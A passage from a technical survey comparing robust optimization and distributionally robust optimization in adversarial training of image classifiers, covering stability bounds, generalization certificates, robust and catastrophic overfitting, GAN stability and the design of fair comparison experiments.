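That search loses the guarantee that came from working with all distributions at once, because the expected loss is not in general concave in the means and standard deviations. The family also cannot split its weight between two opposite corners of the box without covering the corners in between, because the pixels vary independently. Dong and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem for distributions with bounded densities that vary at a controlled rate, so the gradient at the worst distribution is the correct one for training the model if that distribution is unique. They say their algorithm cannot reach the global maximum but report that it solves the problem reliably in experiments. With k samples per ascent step, it is also about k times slower than PGD training with the same number of steps. They offer faster versions in which a neural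 network generates the distribution from the image. Against a normally trained model, samples from their learned distributions were about as damaging as PGD attacks from random starting points but farther apart, with an average distance of 1.95 rather than 1.56.

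## Stability when the training sample changes: theory and tests of overfitting

The convergence proofs assume a fixed training set. Uniform stability describes how the learned model changes when one training example is replaced. It matters for adversarial training because robust models overfit in a way that ordinary models rarely do.

### From one replaced example to the gap on new data

Write h(θ; z) for the loss that training minimizes on example z. Under RO, this is the worst loss within distance ε of z. Suppose that a training procedure, possibly randomized, learns the parameters θ_S from a training set S. The procedure is κ-uniformly stable if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example,

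$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta_{S};z)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta_{S'};z)\right]+\kappa\quad\text{for every example } z$$

The expectation averages over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws examples. If this holds, the expected difference between the average loss on new data and the average loss on the training data is at most κ.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the proof from earlier work. The model θ_S is trained on n examples, and z′ is another example drawn from the same distribution. The loss of θ_S at z′ is a test loss. If z′ replaces the i-th training example and a second model is trained on the new set, that model's loss at z′ is a training loss. On average it equals the first model's training loss, because all the examples come from the same distribution. So the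 average gap between test and training loss is the average difference between the losses at z′ of two models whose training sets differ in one example.

Uniform stability bounds the generalization gap, not the loss itself. A procedure that returns the same parameters for every training sample has κ = 0, even if those parameters give a high loss.

### Why more data does not remove RO's extra term

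To bound κ for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), we can compare two runs, one on S and one on S′, that draw examples in the same order. With n examples, the runs draw the one that differs about once every n steps. That step increases the distance between the two parameter vectors by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G is the largest possible norm of the loss's parameter gradient. At every other step both runs use the same example, so the distance never increases if the loss is convex and smooth in θ and the steps are small enough. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2GαT/n, so the gap is at most 2G²αT/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

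Under RO, a step on the same example can separate the runs, because the two models may have different worst perturbations. Both perturbed inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. With L_θθ and L_θz limiting, as before, how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1;z)-\nabla h(\theta_2;z)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2L_{\theta z}\,\varepsilon$$

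The last term remains even when the two models are almost identical. In the one-parameter example with input 1, label 1 and ε = 0.5, a model just below θ = 1 has gradient −0.5, and one just above has gradient 1.5. After one step of size 0.1, they are about 0.2 apart, however close they were before.

For losses convex in θ, Xiao and colleagues add up these separations and obtain

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;G\left(2L_{\theta z}\,\varepsilon+\frac{2G}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t$$

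With G = L_θz = 1, ε = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the first term in the bracket is 0.02 and the second is 0.00004. More data can reduce only the second. Their bound for nonconvex losses with shrinking step sizes has a similar term that more data cannot remove. If the loss is strongly convex in θ, the bound stops growing with T but still has a part proportional to ε that remains however much data is added.

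This gives a possible explanation of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data while it falls on test data. As training goes on, the optimization error shrinks but the bound on the generalization gap grows, and eventually the gap dominates. In the convex case, we can calculate the number of steps that minimizes the sum of the bounds on the optimization error and the gap. With the constants above and a starting point at distance 1 from the optimum, the best total step length αT is about 7 for RO and about 158 for ERM, so early stopping is much more valuable under RO. Averaging the parameters across steps also helps, since it halves the bound on the gap.

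The experiments fit this account. Xiao and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. On the three smaller data sets, robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100 of 200, when the step size first dropped. With a fixed step size and ε between 2 and 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, robust test accuracy fell faster for larger ε, as the bound predicts. But a larger ε also makes the task harder in other ways, and the runs have no error bars, so the pattern does not establish that this mechanism is the cause.

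An upper bound also does not show that the gap is that large. The same paper constructs losses for which the two runs separate by at least a multiple of L_θz ε α√T, so the analysis cannot remove the term entirely for the whole class of losses it covers. However, these losses are piecewise linear and are not the adversarial losses of trained networks. The lower bound also applies to the distance between parameters, and two distant parameter vectors can have the same test loss.

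*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) averages over training sets drawn from the true distribution instead of requiring stability for the worst possible pair of training sets. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, its bound depends on how much the gradients vary between examples and on the loss at the starting point. The part of the bound that shrinks with n can become smaller, but the term proportional to ε remains, which suggests that the worst-case requirement is not its source.

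### What strong concavity would change

The leftover term disappears if the loss is strongly concave in the input. Nearly identical models then have nearly identical worst-case perturbations, as in the convergence proof for penalized DRO, and the bound returns to 2G²αT/n, the same form as for ERM. The step size must be smaller because the smoothness constant is larger.

Penalized DRO satisfies this condition when its penalty coefficient is above the threshold in that proof. This is the best theoretical argument that DRO is more stable than RO in the learning-theory sense. The same argument works for RO smoothed with a divergence penalty, whose exact gradient is Lipschitz even without strong concavity in the input.

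Xiao and colleagues doubt that the strong concavity condition explains much, because the inner problem does not satisfy it in practice. They also object that a bound shrinking as 1/n does not match the poor generalization people observe in adversarial training. Their objection is about RO, whereas in penalized DRO the condition can hold if the penalty coefficient is large enough, though a coefficient that large may make the adversary weak. The stability guarantee is also for the surrogate loss, so a model whose surrogate loss is nearly the same on training and test data may still have a high RO loss on both.

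### A stable algorithm for the RO loss itself

Smoothing the adversary's problem is one way to remove the term. Another is to leave the adversary alone and change the optimizer. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, do this with a method that keeps two copies of the parameters, working weights w and an anchor u. It alternates two steps:

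1. With u fixed, run an ordinary method such as SGD on the average RO loss plus a penalty for leaving the anchor, (1/n)Σh(w; zᵢ) + (p/2)‖w − u‖².
2. Move the anchor part of the way to the result, u ← u + αp(w − u).

The penalty applies to the weights, and the adversary can search the full box. Suppose first that the RO loss is convex in the weights. The penalty makes the first problem strongly convex, so it has a single minimizer. Replacing one of n examples changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2G/n, so by strong convexity the minimizer moves by at most 2G/(np). This bound holds even if the loss has kinks, because the proof does not require comparing the gradients of one example at two different models.

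The second step is gradient descent on the Moreau envelope of the average RO loss, which is smooth. The step itself does not push two anchors apart, and the change in w adds at most αp × 2G/(np) = 2Gα/n to the distance between them. After T moves of the anchor,

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2G^2\alpha T}{n}$$

plus a term for solving the first problem inexactly. No term in ε is left.

For convex losses, the method's envelope has the same global minimizers as the average RO loss. In the one-parameter example with p = 2, any anchor between 0.75 and 1.75 gives w = 1 exactly, and the anchor then moves towards 1 without cycling. Penalized DRO at γ = 4 is also stable near θ = 1, but only the anchored method still trains against moves of 0.5 there. So a smooth DRO surrogate is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of stability.

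Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so the 2024 paper assumes only weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic in the weights would make the loss convex. This holds for RO whenever the original loss is smooth in the weights. The penalty for leaving the anchor, p, must exceed the amount of negative curvature to be cancelled. With shrinking anchor steps, the gap is then at most of order T^q/n for some q < 1, while the corresponding bound for SGD has an additional term of order T^q ε.

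The result holds only if the learner solves the first step to an accuracy of about 1/n. Xiao and colleagues put the number of iterations this takes at order n² in the convex case, the same as for SGD. For the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion iterations, ignoring constants, whereas 200 passes through the data process 10 million examples. The bound also applies to the exact worst-case loss, which the experiments approximate with PGD, so an attack that misses the worst perturbation is as much of a problem as before. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between weak convexity and real networks as a limitation.

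In their experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255, robust test accuracy again fell from about epoch 100 under SGD, but not under the anchored method. On CIFAR-10 they also measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, for both the RO loss and TRADES, a variant that penalizes changes in the prediction within the box.

| Training loss and data | SGD | Anchored SGD | Gain |
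|---|---|---|---|
| RO | 50.80% | 51.66% | 0.86 |
| RO, extra data | 58.41% | 59.14% | 0.73 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% | 3.32 |
| TRADES, extra data | 59.45% | 62.76% | 3.31 |

The optimizer's gains barely change when data is added. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that overfitting and shortage of data contribute separately, as in the bound for SGD. The evidence for RO itself is modest, since it adds less than one point while the extra data adds more than seven. It is also unclear whether uniform stability produces the gains, because keeping a running average of the weights (the method's limit as p goes to zero) performs about as well in practice without a guarantee of uniform stability.

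### Certificates for unseen data

Stability bounds the generalization gap for one training procedure, whereas a certificate is an upper bound on the loss on unseen data that holds for any model training produces. For penalized DRO, Sinha and colleagues use the training data to compute an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the true one.

The bound starts from weak duality, applied to the true distribution P₀ instead of the training data. For any price γ,

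$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\text{error}$$

Training already computes the first two terms on the right. The error term allows for the average surrogate being lower on the training examples than on new ones. Because training chooses θ after seeing the examples, the error term must be large enough for every model in the class at once, so it grows with the variety of losses the class can produce. It also grows with the largest possible loss and the required confidence, and shrinks as n grows.

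Sinha and colleagues note that their bound is tight at the level of robustness the trained model achieves, which is the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations under penalty γ. The example with data points 1 and 7 and loss z²/2 illustrates this if we ignore sampling error. At γ = 3, the bound is 15 + 3ρ and the average transport cost is 1. At ρ = 1, the bound therefore equals the exact worst-case loss of 18. At ρ = 4, the bound is 27, while the exact value is 24.5. These results assume that the attack finds the true value of the surrogate.

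Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound the error term for a much wider range of adversaries. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and B and changes at a bounded rate as the input moves. They prove that, for any a > 0, the lowest worst-case loss on the training data differs from the lowest on the true distribution by less than 2Dₙ + a in either direction. Each direction fails with probability at most exp(−2a²n/B²). The trained model's worst-case loss is within 4Dₙ + a of the lowest possible, plus any remaining optimization error, and the probability that this fails has a similar bound.

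Here Dₙ measures the variety of the model class. For RO,

$$D_n=\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^B\sqrt{\log N(s)}\,ds$$

where N(s) is the number of loss functions needed to approximate every loss in the class to within s.

Earlier guarantees covered only p-Wasserstein distances. The new guarantees cover adversaries who can move examples freely within ε and are penalized only for moving them further. In classification, they also cover adversaries who reweight the examples as well as moving them. The guarantees also improve at a fixed, small radius r, the relevant case for adversarial training. According to Birrell and Shen, one earlier bound contains the factor r^−(p−1), which grows without limit as the radius shrinks, and others do not go to zero as n grows if the radius stays fixed. The new bound does not depend on the radius and goes to zero as n grows, provided the model class is not too rich.

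The theorem gives DRO no statistical advantage over RO. In RO, the special case where moves beyond ε are forbidden, the adversary adds nothing to Dₙ compared with ordinary training. If the adversary can move beyond ε at a penalty that grows as the q-th power of the extra distance, it adds about as much to Dₙ as q additional model parameters would, which hardly matters for a network with millions of parameters.

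The proof bounds the gap for every model in the class at once, so the bound holds for whichever model SGD returns. If Dₙ goes to zero, the true gap under RO also goes to zero, so the term in the stability bound that more data does not remove overstates the gap for very large n.

The guarantee is informative only when n is large relative to the number of parameters. Suppose N(s) = (B/s)^d, a typical form for a model with d parameters. Then 2Dₙ is about 21B√(d/n), which falls below B, the largest possible loss, only with about 450 or more training examples per parameter. A network with 11 million parameters trained on 50,000 images has about 0.005 examples per parameter, so the guarantee is uninformative for both RO and DRO, and one has to look at what happens in training.

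### Wasserstein DRO also overfits

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Wasserstein DRO shows the same robust overfitting as RO. They attribute this to a Wasserstein budget that covers the attack but not the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from.

They add a second budget. In their ambiguity set the adversary first moves the data, up to a Wasserstein distance r, to an intermediate distribution Q̃. It then changes the probabilities, up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence b:

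$$\mathcal{P}=\left\{Q:\;\text{there is a }\tilde Q\text{ with }W_p(\hat P,\tilde Q)\le r\text{ and }\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\,\|\,Q)\le b\right\}$$

This is the reversed divergence. It allows weight on points outside the finite training sample, so the set can contain a continuous true distribution.

The practical algorithm is simpler. It first uses Wasserstein DRO to perturb each example in a batch, adjusting the perturbation penalty during training. It then reweights the perturbed examples to maximize their weighted average loss within the budget b, without adding new points. For a batch of two, the default b = 0.1 would let the weight on the example with the higher loss rise from 50% to about 71%.

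The experiments compare four methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 network, 200 epochs and three random seeds. UDR-AT is a form of Wasserstein DRO by Bui and colleagues. HR, by Bennouna and colleagues, is effectively RO with a similar reweighting in this setting. The experiments measure accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10: best epoch | Last epoch | Fall | CIFAR-100: best epoch | Last epoch | Fall |
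|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RO | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 | 29.37% | 21.87% | 7.50 |
| Wasserstein DRO (UDR-AT) | 53.23% | 46.60% | 6.63 | 29.35% | 22.07% | 7.28 |
| RO with reweighting (HR) | 51.23% | 47.32% | 3.90 | 28.35% | 21.15% | 7.20 |
| Wasserstein DRO with reweighting | 51.95% | 48.58% | 3.36 | 28.95% | 23.09% | 5.86 |

Replacing RO with Wasserstein DRO reduced the fall by about one point on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the fall on CIFAR-10 was 6.83 points with RO and 6.81 with DRO. If stability is measured by robust overfitting, letting the examples share a movement budget, as DRO does, hardly improves it.

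Reweighting had a larger effect, roughly halving the fall on CIFAR-10 whether the perturbations came from RO or DRO, though it did much less on CIFAR-100. The improvement is at the end of training. At their best epochs, the reweighted methods were less robust than the methods they modify on both data sets, and plain RO at its best epoch was more robust than every method at its last epoch. (The best epoch is the one with the highest test accuracy, so the best-epoch figures are slightly too high for every method.) Someone who uses a validation set to decide when to stop would therefore gain little from reweighting. Reweighting also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, raising b from 0 to 0.2 reduced it from 84.8% to 80.4%.

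Liu and colleagues also prove that if training uses a slightly larger Wasserstein budget than the attack, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−bn)(4/δ)^m, the RO loss on the true distribution is no higher than the training objective. Here m is the number of balls of a small radius δ needed to cover the space of possible inputs. This certificate holds for all models simultaneously and does not depend on the size of the network.

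The guarantee is vacuous unless b exceeds m log(4/δ)/n. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But m still grows exponentially with the number of directions. Even with only two balls per direction, m would be 2²⁶, or about 67 million. With 50,000 examples, b would then have to exceed 1,800, but the experiments used 0.1. The theorem motivates the second budget, but it cannot explain the measured improvement.

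### RO against attacks, DRO against sampling error

The HR results suggest a division of labour in which RO handles the attack on each example and DRO handles the uncertainty about the sample. Logistic regression shows exactly what the combination does. Like the ordinary loss, the RO loss of an example is convex in x and never rises by more than ‖θ‖\* per unit of distance. Applying constrained DRO to it, with distance as the cost and labels locked, therefore adds the same penalty on the weights:

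$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y_i\theta^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\right)\right)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*$$

The limit ε describes how far an attacker can move an input and does not depend on the amount of data. The budget ρ describes how far the sample may be from the true distribution, so it can shrink as n grows. If the true distribution lies within ρ of the data, this objective is an upper bound on the RO loss for new examples. It is also convex in θ, so using both ε and ρ does not worsen convergence. For the two examples with yθᵀx equal to 0 and 5, ‖θ‖\* = 1 and ε = 1, the RO loss is 0.67, and setting ρ = 0.1 raises it to 0.77.

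A large ρ makes the model needlessly cautious because the ball contains many distributions that could not plausibly have produced the data. Selvi and colleagues shrink this set in their work on adversarially robust logistic regression with intersecting Wasserstein balls, using a second data set from a related source. The adversary's distribution must lie within one distance of the training data and within another distance of the second data set.

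Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance along a line, with the training data at 0 and the auxiliary data at −1. If the true distribution is within 0.7 of the training data, its average loss can exceed the loss at 0 by up to 0.7. If it is also within 1.2 of the auxiliary data, the excess is at most 0.2. But if the auxiliary data are farther from the true distribution than assumed, the intersection of the two neighborhoods may exclude the true distribution, and the bound on new examples then no longer holds.

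## Experiments that observe the training run

Convergence and stability bounds limit how badly a training run can go, while experiments measure how large the gradients get in practice, whether the loss keeps falling, how much the outcome depends on the random seed, and how many runs fail. For image classifiers, most of these measurements come from RO. The clearest evidence of an unstable distributional adversary comes from an adversary that reweights examples instead of moving them.

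### Gradient norms and loss curves under RO

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, trained Wide ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ERM and with RO under maximum-norm and Euclidean perturbations of several radii. They recorded the largest parameter gradient of any example in a batch and divided the RO value by the ERM value at the same iteration. They summarized each run by the fourth root of the average fourth power of this ratio, which rose with the radius on both data sets and in both norms.

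The fourth power gives spikes a lot of weight. If one iteration has a ratio of 10 and 99 have a ratio of 1, the summary is 3.2. Large gradients matter for uniform stability because the bounds contain the square of the largest gradient norm, but they don't show that a run is unsteady. The ratio can also rise because the ERM gradients are small, since ERM can bring the loss on its training examples close to zero and the gradients shrink with it.

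Loss curves give more direct evidence. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent with constant steps of any size. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps make the loss jump about at first, but after some point it only falls. Under RO with maximum-norm perturbations, that point need not exist. For any ε and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss is still above a positive constant after that many steps, and on which it rises again infinitely often. (The data set depends on the number of steps. On any fixed data set that a linear model can separate robustly, the RO loss still falls to zero at a rate of about 1/t.)

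A single example is enough to make the loss rise. Suppose the input is (1, 0.3) with label +1, ε = 0.6, the step size is 1, and both weights start at zero. The adversary can reverse the sign of the second input, so the best value for the second weight is zero. After two steps this weight is 0.01 and the loss is 0.567. The third step moves the weight past zero, where the loss has a kink, to −0.12, and the loss rises to 0.582. These overshoots shrink as the model fits the data, because the whole gradient shrinks. Constrained DRO with distance as the cost has the same kink in its penalty ρ‖θ‖\*, but the penalty's slope stays at ρ however well the model fits. With constant steps, a weight that should be zero therefore keeps oscillating around zero.

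Feng and Paudice also measured the sharpness of neural networks, which is the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters. On a quadratic with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the iterates diverge if h exceeds 2/η. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. Under RO, sharpness first rose and then oscillated downward to well below 2/η, across several architectures, data sets and attacks.

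Feng and Paudice computed the curvature with the adversarial examples held fixed, which is standard because the alternative takes too much computation, so their results don't establish that RO is the steadier method. In the earlier example, the model predicts θx, with input 1, label 1 and ε = 0.5. The curvature is at most 4.5 at either of the adversary's two moves, far below the stability limit of 20 for steps of 0.1. RO training still cycles around θ = 1 because the adversary switches between the two moves, and curvature computed with the examples fixed leaves out that switch. In practice, according to *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to the learning-rate schedule, training time, weight decay and early stopping.

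### Sudden collapse in single-step training

PGD needs several gradient computations per batch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda, needs less computation because it takes a single step to the edge of the box. Training on FGSM examples sometimes ends in "catastrophic overfitting". *SORA* (2026) reports that when this happens, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual.

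The most detailed record of a collapse is by Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. All three seeds collapsed, between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Checkpoints every 100 batches show more of what happened:

| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
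|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine shows that FGSM had stopped pointing towards the perturbations that PGD finds. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 4d(1 − d), where d = 1 is the edge of the box. The loss rises at first, so FGSM jumps to the edge, where the loss is back at zero. It misses the peak of 1 at d = 1/2, which smaller steps would have found. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some FGSM examples lower the loss, and that a few of these appear before the collapse.

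The training loss barely reflects the collapse in robust accuracy. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their current values, recomputing the attack along the way. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by a relative 69–77% from the start of this line to its end, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack was no better as a warning, since it rose to 86%. The cosine did give some warning when measured at finer resolution, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse.

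Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that the training loss doesn't oppose. The flat path supports the claim that the loss doesn't oppose the drift, but doesn't show why the weights moved in that direction. Pan resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy drops. This works for a modified single-step method, which otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. It doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where Pan says the drift is biased and shifts the average too.

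Single-step RO doesn't always collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the single-step attack during training. In its curves for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, also at ε = 8/255, accuracy rises smoothly and the loss falls steadily, with only gradual robust overfitting late in the run.

Because the collapse is a failure of the adversary's search, it affects DRO only through the inner problem. Penalized DRO has some protection when the penalty is above the strong-concavity threshold, because even a single ascent step of suitable size then brings the input closer to the worst perturbation. Below the threshold, this guarantee no longer holds, and a single step can miss the worst perturbation as FGSM does.

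### A distributional adversary that destabilizes training

In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) train a classifier against a second model that weights each training example. This adversary maximizes the weighted loss minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its weights from uniform weights. It does not change the inputs, and it is meant to protect groups that are rare in the training data.

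In a toy test, they trained a linear classifier on two groups, one severely under-represented, and let the adversary take between 1 and 100 gradient steps per classifier update. They ran each setting with five seeds and tracked accuracy on both groups. When the classifier and adversary each took one step simultaneously, every run converged to the solution where the two groups have equal accuracy. With more adversary steps the runs became less stable, and with 100 they failed to converge. This happened even with a linear adversary, where the problem is convex in the classifier's parameters and concave in the adversary's, so any point where both gradients vanish is a global saddle point.

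A learner may be unable to settle at a saddle point even when one exists. Suppose two equally common groups have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², which are equal at θ = 0, and let τ = 0.1. At θ = 0.05, an exact adversary puts 88% of the weight on the second group. With a step size of 0.1, the learner then overshoots to −0.11, where the adversary puts 99% of the weight on the first group, and the model keeps alternating between about 0.11 and −0.11. The loss has a curvature of 2 when the weights are fixed, but the adversary's response raises it to 42 near θ = 0, above the stability limit of 20 for this step size.

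The adversary can instead adjust the log-odds of its weights by gradient steps of size 1. If it takes one step for each of the learner's, the weights change gradually, and near the solution the pair spirals inward, getting about 6% closer with each step. If it takes 100, the cycling returns. With a step size below about 0.047, the learner would converge even against the exact adversary, so smaller classifier steps might also have stabilized the 100-step runs of Michel and colleagues.

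The same reasoning applies to Wasserstein DRO, where the smoothness constant L_φ of the penalized objective includes the adversary's response. A strong inner solver is harmless if the learner's steps are small enough for L_φ. For attacks on individual images, extra steps also have a benefit that the toy test lacks, because several small steps can find perturbations that FGSM misses by taking one large step. The 100-step failure is therefore no reason to expect a long PGD attack to destabilize RO.

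Michel and colleagues suggest another explanation for why robust accuracy falls as the adversary takes more steps, which is that simultaneous updates keep the adversary from singling out mislabelled or unusually hard examples. Their explanation concerns which solution the run finds, and a run could settle steadily on a bad solution.

Their larger experiments on text and images show how much the results vary between seeds. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the worst-performing group over five runs. The three methods in the middle of the table compute the weights directly from the losses. CVaR (conditional value at risk) uses only the fraction of examples with the highest losses.

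| Method | BiasedSST (text) | FDCL18 (text) | Waterbirds (images) | CelebA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.97 | 7.00 | 2.02 | 2.29 |
| DRO, χ² | 1.61 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 2.03 |
| DRO, Kullback–Leibler | 2.16 | 6.41 | 0.95 | 3.58 |
| DRO, CVaR | 6.82 | 7.64 | 14.27 | 7.50 |
| DRO, learned weights | 7.33 | 1.66 | 3.01 | 9.15 |

The χ² version varies less across runs than ERM on three of the four data sets, and CVaR varies more on all four. DRO's effect on repeatability therefore depends on the version, even among adversaries that only reweight. Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and a small spread can mean that every run does badly. On BiasedSST, for example, ERM's accuracy on the worst-served group averages only 2%.

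### Stability in generative networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce data such as images, while a discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from real data. GANs are notoriously hard to train, and two results about stabilizing their training can be mistaken for results about DRO.

Li, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Adversarial Networks*, report that generators are much more stable when trained against "distributional adversaries", discriminators that evaluate a whole batch of samples at once instead of one sample at a time. On data from eight clusters, an ordinary GAN reproduced one cluster at a time and oscillated between them, while both versions of their method recovered all eight. On MNIST, their generators matched the true frequencies of the ten digits more consistently across repeated runs.

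The word "distributional" here refers to the discriminator's input. The method has no ambiguity set and perturbs no inputs. A GAN's generator can miss a cluster of the data because the discriminator gives it almost no gradient there, and evaluating whole batches restores some of that gradient. This problem doesn't arise for a classifier in adversarial training, where every example has its own label and loss, so the classifier cannot drop a cluster from its training data. The experiments of Li and colleagues that are closest to classification adapt a classifier of product reviews from one type of product to another, and even there the gain in consistency is mixed. Over five runs, one version of the method had a smaller standard deviation than the ordinary method in 10 of 12 tasks, and the other version did in only 6.

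The Wasserstein GAN uses the same distance as Wasserstein DRO for a different purpose. Its discriminator estimates the distance between generated and real data, and the generator tries to reduce it. This helps because the distance, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks smoothly as the generated data approach the real data. In DRO, the distance is used to limit or penalize the adversary's changes to the data, while the learner minimizes a classification loss. Smooth changes in the distance don't make that loss smooth in the parameters. The Wasserstein GAN is not reliably stable either. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods*, note that its inventors found it unstable at high learning rates and with momentum-based optimizers such as Adam.

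GAN training also usually keeps the discriminator's parameters from one update to the next, whereas PGD starts afresh on every batch. Fiez and colleagues tested a one-parameter GAN in which ordinary alternating updates circled the solution indefinitely. Restarting the discriminator before each generator update and giving it ten steps of ascent made the generator converge. So part of the instability of GANs comes from carrying the adversary over between updates, which standard adversarial training doesn't do.

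### A fair test of RO against penalized DRO

None of these experiments compares RO with penalized Wasserstein DRO across many seeds at matched robustness. Liu and colleagues' study of robust overfitting comes closest, but it uses only three seeds per method, and its Wasserstein adversary adjusts the penalty during training.

Yadav and colleagues ran GAN experiments that are a good model for such a test. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 at five learning rates, with five seeds per rate, and counted the runs that collapsed. A standard GAN collapsed in 20 of 25 runs, a version whose generator anticipates several discriminator updates in 14, and their own method in 1. Varying the learning rate matters because a method can look stable at the one setting its designers tuned. But five seeds per setting are few, because a method that never fails in five runs could still have a true failure rate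 as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After 20 runs without a failure, that upper limit falls to 14%.

For RO and DRO, the hardest part is to match the attacks, because a fixed price weakens the adversary as the model flattens. A useful test would train four versions of the same network, with smooth units and Euclidean distance throughout:

| Version | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|
| Penalized DRO | Fixed γ |
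| RO, fixed | Fixed ε, chosen in pilot runs so that the final model is as robust as the penalized one |
| RO, matched | ε reset at each epoch to the root-mean-square distance that the penalized adversary moved its inputs |
| Constrained DRO | Squared-distance budget reset at each epoch in the same way, with γ adjusted to meet it |

If penalized DRO failed less often than fixed RO but no less often than matched RO, the weakening attack would explain the difference. If it also failed less often than matched RO, comparing it with constrained DRO would help show whether the fixed penalty coefficient or the shared budget was responsible. Every version would need the same number of attack steps and the same learning rates, with some runs on each side of the strong-concavity threshold.

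The experimenters would have to define failure in advance, for example as a 20-point fall in accuracy under a long PGD attack with several random starts, on held-out images and at the same radius for every version. Pan's measurements show that the training loss cannot be the criterion. The collapse Pan measured took about 75 batches, so they would need to check more often than once per epoch. At each check they could also record gradient norms and the gap between the loss under the training attack and the loss under the long PGD attack. A widening gap would indicate that the inner search was failing. If the gap stayed small while the loss under the long PGD attack kept oscillating, the problem would be in the learner's steps.

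## Experiments that compare the trained models

Most published comparisons of RO and DRO test the finished models by attacking the test images and counting how many each model still classifies correctly. These scores give evidence about whether a model's loss is stable when its inputs change, but little about how steadily the model trained. They also depend heavily on how the experimenters match the methods and how strong the attacks are.

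### Matched budgets and reliable attacks

RO has a radius ε and penalized DRO has a price γ, so a fair comparison has to translate one into the other. Sinha and colleagues train the penalized model first. They then measure how far the adversary moves the training inputs of the finished model, and give RO the root-mean-square distance:

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i^*-z_i\|_2^2$$

This rule is sensible, but it matches only the average perturbation sizes. If the penalized adversary moves one input by 0.1 and another by 0.7, the rule gives ε = 0.5, and the RO adversary may then move the first input five times as far. The rule also uses only perturbations from the end of training, although their sizes can change during training under a fixed penalty weight. These mismatches matter because training against larger perturbations usually improves accuracy under strong attacks and lowers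 it on unaltered images. A test at a single radius can therefore favour whichever method trained closer to that radius.

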